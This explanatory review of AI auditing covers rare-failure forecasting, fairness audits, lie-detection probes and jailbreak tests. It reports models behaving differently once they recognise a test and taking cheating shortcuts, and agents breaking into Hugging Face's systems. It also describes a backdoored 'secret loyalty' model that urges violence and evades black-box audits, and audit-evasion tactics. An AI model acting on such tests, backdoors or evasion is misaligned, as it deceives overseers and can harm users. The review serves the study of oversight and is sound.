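A model that can tell tests from real use can behave differently in each, even without a secret key. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that models often remark that an interaction is a test and speculate about what it measures, and that they occasionally change their behaviour as a result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs of one task that tempted it to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The post describes its results as very tentative.

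Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the description was correct.

If a model behaves differently on inputs it classifies as likely tests, more queries of that kind can't show how often it fails on other inputs. Even 3 million answers without a failure would put an upper bound on its failure rate only for the inputs it classifies as tests.

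## Forecasting rare failures from small samples

An auditor who has seen no failures in 1,000 tests can say only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000 (the rule of three). To say more without running many more tests, the auditor needs a finer measurement than "failed" or "didn't fail". If two inputs both got a safe answer, one might never fail while the other fails once in every 50 attempts. Several research groups have measured how close each test input comes to failing and used the results to predict failures among untested inputs.

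### How often a single input fails

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random, with more likely tokens picked more often. An unlikely pick can turn a refusal into an answer, so the model may fail on a request in one run and not in the next. The *failure probability* of an input, p, is the share of runs that would fail if someone repeated the input indefinitely. A model's overall failure rate is the average of p over all inputs.

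In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark to five openly available models, 10,000 times each. None of the requests used a jailbreak. For comparison, the researchers collected one answer to each request with randomness turned off, so that the model always picked the most likely token.

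| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one run without randomness | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one answer per request, the last four models look almost equally safe, but after 10,000 runs, Llama-3.1-8B has failed on about four times as many requests as Olmo-3-7B.

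These shares are accurate only if the grader, another language model, hardly ever raises a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to fail at least once in 10,000 answers, even if the model never actually failed. False alarms must have been much rarer than that for Olmo-3-7B, since 82% of its requests had no flags in 10,000 answers. We can't draw the same conclusion from the figures for Llama-3.1-8B.

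The wording of a request matters as much as luck. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without changing the meaning or trying to get around the safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated failure probability rose from 5 in a trillion with the original wording to 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. In a test of 100 requests, with 100 runs per wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewordings. We therefore can't predict much from a precise measurement of p for one wording about how the model will respond when other people phrase the same request differently.

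### Extending the trend to more inputs

A larger collection of inputs will usually contain worse ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a formula for how much worse. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one input in n reaches, which is roughly the failure probability of the worst input among n. For large n, they assume that

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = A + B ln n

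where A and B are constants for a given model and type of input. The tester finds them by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extends the line to larger n.

The double logarithm is easier to understand by looking at −ln p, which is zero for an input that always fails and grows as failures become rarer. If the formula holds, every tenfold increase in the number of inputs shrinks −ln p for the worst input by the same fraction.

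Suppose the worst 1% of inputs each fail in at least 1 of every 1,000 runs on average, and the worst 0.1% in at least 1 of every 100. If p is this minimum failure rate, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. The tester assumes it will fall by a third again each time the group becomes ten times smaller.

| Number of inputs | −ln p for the worst input | Failure probability of the worst input |
|---|---|---|
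| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% (forecast) |

A tester who has tried 1,000 inputs, none of which fails more than about 1% of the time, would expect to find one among 100,000 that fails about one time in eight. Multiplying the highest failure rate by ten for every tenfold increase in inputs would instead give 100% for the worst of 100,000 and an impossible 1,000% for the worst of a million.

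The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern. They give reasons to expect it in language models but don't prove that it must occur.

Small measurement errors have a larger effect the further the line is extended. If the worst 0.1% of inputs in the example failed once in 200 runs instead of once in 100, the forecast for 100,000 inputs would drop from 13% to 4%. If they failed once in 50 runs, it would rise to 29%. Fitting ten points instead of two helps, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are still sensitive to which inputs happen to be in the test set.

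The method needs fewer inputs than direct testing, but not always fewer queries. A tester who sees only text needs thousands of runs to measure a failure probability near 1 in 1,000, so measuring 1,000 inputs this way could take millions of queries. Running 100,000 new inputs once each takes 100,000 queries, and in the example it would show about five failures from the worst 1% of inputs alone. But running each input once wouldn't show whether any of them fails routinely, which the forecast is meant to predict.

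Jones and colleagues avoided most of this sampling by using token probabilities. In their main experiments, they calculated how likely a model was to write one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. An auditor who can see only the model's text output can't do this. The method also misses answers that give the same information in different words.

### How accurate the forecasts were

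The main experiments covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 inputs for each, made forecasts from small samples, and compared them with the highest probabilities among the rest. When they forecast from 900 inputs to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sizes, from as few as 100 test inputs, 72% were that close.

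Across that wider range, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. If 72% of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of these errors were in forecasts of very small probabilities, because the chance that a model writes one exact sentence is usually tiny.

For safety, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. Fitting a line to the highest scores gave forecasts that were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method of fitting a bell curve to all the scores.

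A smaller experiment came closer to what an outside tester could do. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per input from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of the harmful information. Forecasts for up to 10,000 inputs were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In cases where every test input failed less than half the time but some later input failed more than half the time, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

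These experiments used models from 2024, which are now several generations old. The forecasts extended to at most 500,000 inputs, a thousand times the size of the test set, while a popular chatbot receives billions of messages a day. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but they didn't test it.

### Inputs missing from the sample

The forecast assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution. Even when they do, the sample may be too small to contain the worst kind of input. Suppose one input in 20,000 is of a kind that always causes failure. A test set of 1,000 has a 95% chance of containing none, so the forecast for 100,000 inputs would still be 13%. But 100,000 real inputs would contain about five of them, and the worst input's true failure probability would be 100%. The forecast would also miss a trigger that is absent from the test distribution,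 however large the sample.

This problem also occurs with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to eleven newer open models, using user prompts that a filter had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

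Schwarzer and Niekum also explain why forecasts can be too high or too low. The usual way of fitting a line to ten points tends to make it slightly too steep, which pushes the forecast up. A sample that misses a rare kind of input pushes the forecast down, as does a tail that rises faster than a straight line. Testers therefore can't count on the overestimates in the first set of experiments as a safety margin elsewhere.

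Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast fits. In two artificial settings, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. Only someone who can train the model can use this method. The model may also learn to get better risk scores without becoming safer, so they recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

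### Importance sampling

If a model fails on one run in 10,000, 500 runs have a 95% chance of showing no failure. *Importance sampling*, a long-established statistical method, addresses this problem by sampling from a modified model that fails more often and then correcting for the change. It weights each failing answer by the probability that the original model would write exactly that answer, divided by the probability that the modified model would.

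Suppose the modified model fails in 50 of 500 samples, and the original model was a thousand times less likely to write each of those 50 answers. Each failure then has a weight of 0.001. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by the 500 samples gives an estimated failure probability of 0.0001.

With equal weights like these, the estimate would typically be within about 13% of the true value, and direct sampling would need over half a million runs to be as precise. Real weights are very uneven, so a few answers can dominate the total. The modified model may also fail in different ways from the original, so the sample can miss the original's important failures.

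Angell and colleagues report a smaller reduction in the number of samples needed. Their method matched the estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they say 500 are enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The method also worked for two failures that don't involve harmful requests: inventing facts and flattering the user.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures, where the method would be most useful. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, that many samples contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time. The researchers left out requests that produced no failures in those samples. 10,000 samples are far too few to check an estimate of 5 in a trillion, so the change from that figure to 1.5 in 1,000 shows that rewording matters, but not exactly how much.

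An independent test was less favourable. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, using 1,024 samples per estimate. Its errors were 31%, 44% and 129% for three categories of harmful request with true failure probabilities of roughly 3%, 4% and 0.3%. Direct sampling with the same number of runs would typically have done better. In the first two categories, though, the modified model produced harmful answers no more often than the original, even though the modification is meant to make them more frequent. The poor results may therefore reflect how this test set up the method.

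The same paper proposes an alternative that leaves the model unchanged. This method pauses the model partway through many answers, drops some that seem headed for a refusal, and continues the more promising ones several times, adjusting each answer's statistical weight to compensate. Its errors in the same three categories were 14%, 16% and 26%.

Importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues use it, requires the model's weights, and the alternative requires access to the model's internal activity. An outside auditor with black-box access can't use either method. A developer can use both, and an auditor may have to trust the developer's results.

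### Estimates without access to the weights

Auditors can still measure some rare behaviour through an ordinary paid interface. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model writes extremely long answers, which waste computing power. It does this by breaking the rare event into a series of more common ones.

The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting started with 1,000 prompts, and the longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens. Varying the prompts behind those answers produced a second set whose answers were all at least that long. The longest tenth of this set had at least 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of the third set had at least 8,118. In the fourth set, about a third of the answers reached the target of 20,000 tokens. Multiplying 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 gives a probability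 of about 1 in 3,000. The process took 3,700 queries, and the same number of direct tests would have produced about one answer that reached the 20,000-token target.

This works because length is a matter of degree, so the tester can tell which prompts are getting closer to the target. A result that is only "blocked" or "not blocked" doesn't show this, and neither does a failure that appears only when the exact trigger is present. The prompts were also artificial, since a mathematical procedure chose their tokens, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the first set. For some of the open models in the study, generating prompts a different way changed the estimate by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as failure rates in real use.

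A developer can test a model under conditions closer to real use by replaying old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the last reply, and has an unreleased model write a new one. The share of bad replies is used to forecast how often the new model will give bad replies after release. Models are also less likely to recognise these replays as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real conversations, but it correctly classified nearly all of the traditional tests.

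In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues compared forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour with what GPT-5-series models did after release. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Most of that error came from differences between the test setup and the real product. They calculate that the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5 with a perfectly realistic setup.

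For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, the forecasts beat that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. Replaying conversations is still direct counting, so the rule of three applies. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

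Outsiders don't have ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. OpenAI tested this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. An auditor with access to a model before release could make useful forecasts of its more common failures. But even if none of the 100,000 replies were bad, the auditor could conclude only that the failure rate for conversations like these was probably below about 1 in 33,000.

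## What audits find with a limited number of queries

An auditor who chooses each query and already knows something about the model often needs far fewer queries than one who replays old conversations. The reduction is largest when the auditor is measuring a property that someone has already defined, such as how a lender treats two groups of applicants. Searching for a fault that nobody has described is harder, and two studies from 2026 reached opposite results.

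### Measuring a gap between two groups

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies audits of *demographic parity*, which compare how often two groups get a favourable decision. If a lender's model approves 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in the other, the gap is 15 percentage points. The auditor knows the characteristics of the applicants in each group but has to query the model to learn its decisions.

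The simplest way to measure the gap in approval rates between two groups is to query the system on random applicants from each group and compare the rates. If both rates are near 50%, measuring the gap to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 1,540 queries in total. Measuring it to within 1 point takes about 38,400, because the number of queries grows with 1/ε², where ε is the largest acceptable error.

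An auditor who knows what family of models the lender uses can do better. Suppose the model approves everyone above some unknown credit score. The auditor could find the cut-off among a million possible scores in twenty queries, as with the million numbered inputs, and then calculate both approval rates without further queries.

Yan and Zhang's general method keeps track of every model in the family that fits the answers so far. Once the gaps of these candidates all lie within 2ε of each other, the auditor reports the midpoint, which is at most ε from the truth. Until then, the auditor picks the query whose less helpful answer leaves the least work. If V is the set of remaining candidates, the number of queries still needed in the worst case is

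Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V[x, y])

where V[x, y] contains the candidates that give answer y to query x, and Cost(V) is 0 once the auditor can stop. Yan and Zhang proved that this many queries are always enough, and that no strategy without random choices can guarantee the result with fewer. The strategy is a tree of questions like Hamoudi's, but a branch ends as soon as the remaining models agree on the gap, even if they disagree about many applicants.

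Finding the best query at each step would take too much computation for most families, so Yan and Zhang designed a practical version that uses random choices. Its guaranteed number of queries is the ideal number multiplied by three factors, each of which grows only with the logarithm of the number of models or inputs. But for a million models and a million inputs, the factors multiply to several thousand, so the guarantee is weak.

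The guarantee is much better for linear classifiers if the auditor can submit any numbers as an application and knows that the features follow bell curves. The auditor runs a separate halving search for each feature. For a model with 20 features, this takes about 1,200 queries to measure the gap to within 1 point, compared with 38,400 for random sampling. Measuring it to within 5 points still takes about 1,100, so most of the advantage disappears. Extra precision requires few additional queries, but each added feature needs its own search, and with enough features random sampling takes fewer queries. Yan and Zhang proved that for any very flexible family of models, there are some populations of applicants for which no method does much better than random sampling.

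### Audits that stay valid when the model changes

A company can pass an audit and then replace its model. Repeating the old queries may not reveal the change, because the company can choose a new model that answers those queries the same way and others differently. Yan and Zhang call an audit *manipulation-proof* if its estimate is within ε of the true value for every model in the family that agrees with all the answers the auditor received.

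This guarantee can require far more queries than an accurate estimate. Suppose a lender's model rejects everyone in one group, and the other group contains 10,000 different applicants whom the model could approve or reject in any combination. Twenty-four random queries are enough to estimate the gap in approval rates to within 25 percentage points with 90% probability, however large the group is. But if the model rejects all 24 applicants, the lender can later approve the other 9,976 without contradicting those answers. To rule out an error above 25 points, the auditor has to query at least 5,000 applicants.

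Knowing the family helps only if the family is restrictive. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, considered a family so flexible that it contains every possible way of deciding on every applicant. After the audit, the range of gaps still open to the company is

2 − (a + b)

where a and b are the shares of the two groups that the auditor has queried. The gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so a range of 2 means that the audit has ruled out nothing. Querying a tenth of each group leaves a range of 1.8. The formula doesn't include the answers or depend on which applicants the auditor chose, so clever choices are no better than random ones.

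Real models are less flexible than this, but many can memorise a set of answers and still perform well on other inputs. Godinot and colleagues argue that random sampling is the best possible audit for these models too. Their proof is weaker for these models because it gives only a minimum for the remaining range. If the auditor queries the same share of each group, that minimum is zero or less, so it doesn't limit how well an audit could do.

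Their experiments, which are more informative, tested 500 settings of four common kinds of model on three data sets, with audits that covered a tenth of the inputs. On two of the data sets, the most flexible models left a range of almost 2. The settings with the best accuracy generally left little room for change, so the audit of an honest company would usually stay valid. But a company that wanted to evade the audit could choose the most flexible setting, which in most cases reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

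The problem is most serious for an audit that happens only once. An auditor who can return without warning and query the system about new, randomly chosen applicants can measure the new model as easily as the old one. Godinot and colleagues recommend giving regulators more than black-box access, or requiring companies to supply certificates of fairness that are easy to check.

All this assumes that the company answers truthfully during the audit. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) allows for a company that corrupts some answers to hide a gap. Its method still works if the chance of corruption is always below one half, but it needs extra queries, and how many depends on how common the corruption is. The method doesn't cover a company that always lies about the same applicants. When the company answers truthfully, the number of queries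 needed for a given family grows no faster than 1/ε, apart from its dependence on how flexible the family is. The method achieves this rate by comparing applicants from different groups directly, without reconstructing the model.

### Choosing queries to a language model

In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) used two small language models in place of a list of every model that the audited model might be, since no auditor could make such a list. They trained both to reproduce the answers received so far, one with the largest gap between groups that still roughly fits those answers and the other with the smallest. The auditor then queries the texts on which the two models disagree most, retrains both, and repeats until their gaps are close together.

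They measured gaps in *AUC*, a score for how well a system ranks things. For a system that rates comments for toxicity, AUC is the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher rating than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A gap of 0.14 between comments about two groups means the system ranks comments about one group much less reliably than comments about the other.

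In one test, the researchers audited a toxicity classifier they had deliberately biased, with a gap of about 0.14. In the other, they audited OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as it matched biographies to professions, where the gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045. The table shows how many queries each method needed to bring its average error over 20 runs below the target.

| System audited | Target error | Random sampling balanced by group | Stand-ins, but random queries | Stand-ins and chosen queries |
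|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

The largest saving was a factor of 41. Most of this came from the stand-ins, which cut the number of queries by a factor of 13 even when the queries were random. Choosing the queries cut the number by a further factor of three. The stand-ins probably helped most with the toxicity classifier because they belong to the same family of language models. With GPT-4.1-mini, which has a different design, the saving at the same target was a factor of about five.

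The last row of the table is a poor test, because an auditor who reported a gap of zero without making any queries would already have been within 0.05 of the truth. The researchers knew the true gap and measured each error against it, but a real auditor would have to rely on the distance between the two stand-ins to decide when to stop. That distance doesn't make the audit manipulation-proof, because the stand-ins don't cover everything a model like GPT-4.1-mini could do.

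### Trading queries for access and computing power

Auditors may lack other resources besides queries. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They had six days to work on seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes this case and examines how far one resource can replace another.

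The study trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks. For each task, it varied the number of queries, the size of the probe, and how much of the audited model the probe could see. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's answer. Higher levels added the raw scores or word probabilities, then the activity of the model's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

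In the first task, the probe estimated the demographic parity gap of a small classifier from 4 to 100 queries. The second task was to spot false answers from a dishonest developer, who responded to some queries with the classifier's output for another, similar input. In the third task, the probe was trained on 100 to 3,000 labelled conversations and then predicted whether a reply from one of four large language models was a lie.

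| Task | Effect of more queries | Effect of more access | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe is large enough | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Spot false answers | Little gain beyond about 100 queries per model | AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Little gain |
| Spot lies | AUC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | AUC rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer and little after that | AUC rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 conversations |

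More queries helped most in estimating the gap because it is a difference between two averages of the model's answers. The auditor needs no other information and only has to decide how many answers to collect.

The probe could not detect false answers from the classifier's decisions alone, no matter how many queries it was trained on. If a developer reports "approved" for an applicant the model rejected, that answer looks like any other. Internal activity is harder to fake because it has to match the input as well as the decision. The probe evaluated each answer separately. An auditor who also queried similar applicants might notice inconsistencies, but the experiment didn't test this.

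Goyal and colleagues measured how far access to a model's hidden layers could make up for fewer training conversations when detecting lies. A probe trained on 100 conversations with access to one hidden layer had an AUC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 of a probe trained on 3,000 conversations without hidden layers. With both the layer and the 3,000 conversations, the AUC was 0.98. This trade-off differed greatly between models. With the text of the replies alone, the AUC was 0.91 for Google's Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral's model, so a rule based on one model about how much access an audit needs might not suit another.

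These results are for the kind of lie in the probe's training data, which came from models instructed to deceive. The probe did much worse on other kinds, such as a model pretending not to know the answer to a dangerous question. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More training conversations often made this slightly worse, probably because the probe became more specialised. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar kind of deception therefore can't rely on more of the same data, or on more access, to make up for a lack of relevant examples.

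### A search that found nearly every planted flaw

The audits so far measured something the auditor had defined in advance. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested whether an AI auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could find faults without knowing where they were or whether there were any.

Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial. From 25 facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness, each model predicted either death within six months or death or dependency at six months. They then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy, which gave 24 flawed models and eight clean ones. There were three kinds of flaw:

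- The model underestimated the risk for a group of patients, such as women with a certain visual problem.
- The model reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that drowsiness, for example, lowered the predicted risk.
- The predicted risk jumped or dropped at an arbitrary value, such as a blood pressure of 159.

The models gave their predictions as *log-odds*, a scale on which subtracting 1 turns a risk of 50% into 27%. Each planted group and jump shifted the prediction by 1.

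GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could see only the models' predictions, but it could write programs to request predictions for any patients it invented. A typical audit took 16 minutes and used 12 programs. The number of individual queries is unknown because Liu and Yang counted programs, and each program could query a model about many patients. The number was probably far larger than a human auditor would send to a chatbot by hand.

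The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the result is effectively 23 successes in 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99% for the success rate. The auditor missed only the weakest of the reversals.

The auditor also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang had decided in advance that a report would pass only if the problem it described had an average effect of at least 0.25 on the log-odds scale. Of the 1,089 reports they could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but small. In about 15% of the 1,089, Liu and Yang couldn't find what the report described in the model at all.

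In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the planted flaw was at the top of the list. This ranking helps only an auditor who already knows that the model has a serious flaw, because GPT-6 Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. The first problem listed passed the test in only six of those audits. These false alarms are easy to handle here because a program can check each report with a few more queries. Checking would take more work if each report needed an expert or an experiment.

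Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program for the same job. It found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the test. But they wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw, gave it a list of established risk factors, and had it measure problems the same way the test did, so its clean record was almost guaranteed. GPT-6 Astra had to supply the medical knowledge and the search method itself, although its instructions gave it an important hint by naming the same three kinds of flaw.

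### A search that found nothing without the right name

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a different kind of fault in three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open language model. The altered models behaved normally unless the user expressed extreme views that would benefit one particular politician if acted on. They then encouraged the user to act, even if this meant violence.

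The fault appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that met the condition (200 per model), so three such conversations would have a 97% chance of showing it at least once. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations when the politician was the right one but the condition was absent, and in at most 1% when the politician was a different one.

Lamerton and Roger then tested how much an auditor had to know to find the loyalty. They used five techniques with prompts written in advance, including direct questions and conversations in which the model wrote both sides. They collected 30 responses for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge. A response counted as a detection if the model admitted the loyalty or acted on it. The table gives totals across the three models.

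| What the auditor knew | Detections |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
| The same, plus the condition that activates this one | 0 of 450 |
| The same as in the second row, plus the politician's name | 21 of 450 |

The zeros are weaker evidence than failures on 1,350 different prompts would be. Each set of 30 responses came from ten prompts used three times, and all three models received the same prompts. The first three rows therefore cover at most 150 different prompts, and the rule of three puts the success rate for prompts like these below about 2%.

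Although the last row shows a low success rate per response, an auditor who knew the politician's name and asked each model 30 direct questions would have caught all three. Direct questions alone produced 11 detections in 90 responses, with at least three for each model. A single detection would have been good evidence, because the unaltered models produced none. The same questions were less successful on three further versions of the middle-sized model, producing one detection in 30 responses for two of them and none for the third.

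Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that chooses each message based on earlier replies. They ran 20 audits of each model at each level of information given to Petri. Its scores for the altered models were mostly no different from those for the unaltered ones until it was given both the politician's identity and the condition. Even then, the fault appeared in only 40% to 50% of the audits of altered models, while the smallest unaltered model gave replies that looked loyal in 70%. Without comparing the two, an auditor would have wrongly concluded that this unaltered model had a planted loyalty.

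An auditor who doesn't know the politician's name could try every combination of politician and condition. With 100 politicians and 50 conditions, testing each pair 20 times would take 100,000 conversations, plus the same tests on an unaltered model for comparison. Lamerton and Roger consider this kind of search impractical for even a moderately broad list, unless the auditor can narrow the list first.

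### Why the results were so different

One reason is the share of inputs that showed the fault. The smallest clinical flaw changed the prediction for 1% of patients, and each of the others affected at least 6%. A random sample of about 300 patients would have a 95% chance of including someone affected by the smallest flaw, and about 50 patients would be enough for any of the others. The loyalty appeared only when a conversation involved both a particular politician and a particular kind of user.

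Suppose one political conversation in 1,000 concerned the right politician and one in 100 met the condition, independently of each other. A random search would need about 300,000 political conversations for a 95% chance of including one with both. Knowing the condition would reduce that to about 3,000, and knowing the politician would reduce it to about 300. These shares are invented, but they show how knowing the politician could help an auditor more than knowing the condition.

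The answers also differed in how much they revealed. A clinical model returned an exact number, so an auditor could measure the effect of one fact about a patient by changing it and comparing the two predictions. If the model had returned only "high risk" or "low risk", an auditor would have seen a planted shift only in patients near the border between the two. The altered language models returned whole paragraphs, but a paragraph of normal advice didn't help an auditor choose which politician to ask about next, much as in the proofs about hidden triggers.

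More detailed output would have helped only a little. On ordinary conversations, the altered models' token probabilities differed from the originals' by an average of less than 0.01 bits per token. Someone who had both sets of probabilities could add up these differences over a few dozen replies and conclude that somebody had changed the model, but they would still not know what the change did.

Prior knowledge mattered in both studies. GPT-6 Astra had a list of all 25 inputs with their meanings, and it could use medical knowledge to judge which way each risk factor should work. It had also been told what kinds of problem to report. Liu and Yang point out that their experiment doesn't show what it would find if nobody named the kinds of flaw. There is no comparable list of the people a model might secretly favour or the situations in which it might do so.

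The two studies differed in their auditors as well as their faults. GPT-6 Astra was a much stronger auditor than a fixed set of prompts, and it could query thousands of patients in seconds. Comparing the studies therefore can't show how much each factor contributed. A stronger auditor with a larger budget might have found the loyalty, although it would have had the same number of combinations to search.

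Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. The clinical study is a counterexample if they mean audits of every kind of model. Using only queries, GPT-6 Astra wrote formulas that accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions. When Liu and Yang also gave it the weights of two clean neural networks, the figure for those networks rose only from 94.7% to 95.1%. Access to a model's internals adds little when an auditor can try almost any relevant input and get an exact answer.

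Casper and colleagues were mainly concerned with systems that have too many possible inputs to test them all, and the evidence supports them for those systems. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which teams tried to discover what hidden goal a language model had learned. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries failed. One failed team is limited evidence, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the training data.

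Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that the training data alone can be very useful. They had another language model read 100 random examples from each of three sets of training data and rate how suspicious each example was. Of the examples with the highest rating, five of seven were planted in the first set, three of five in the second and one of three in the third. An auditor who read those examples would have learned the politician's name, which the black-box audits lacked.

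## What tests of deployed safeguards show

Lamerton and Roger's auditors had to find a specific planted fault. People who attack a public chatbot have an easier target, because any input that gets forbidden help counts as a success. But the provider can monitor their queries and respond by blocking more of them, closing accounts or retraining a classifier. Published tests measure the difficulty in hours of work, dollars or success rates, and their results range from a successful attack within ten minutes to none.

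### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, poses as an attacker to test companies' safeguards. Its testers look for *universal jailbreaks*, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. An attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each request.

In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and over seven hours in the second. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called the increase in time a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

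That ratio depends partly on what others had already published. For the first model, the expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness, while the second model required a new attack. If nobody had published that weakness, breaking the first model might have taken hours instead of ten minutes. The comparison also covers only one pair of models and one of the best-defended topics. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of UK AISI's red team called attack time a "pretty rough metric".

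UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Basic, widely available attacks broke some recent models, while others took specialists many hours to break. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public contest, models' scores on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. UK AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

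### The cost of breaking four models

In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI compared four models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) ran the same 1,000 randomly assembled attacks against each model, along with 500 assembled by an experienced tester. They fixed every attack in advance, so none adapted to a model's answers. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in any one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

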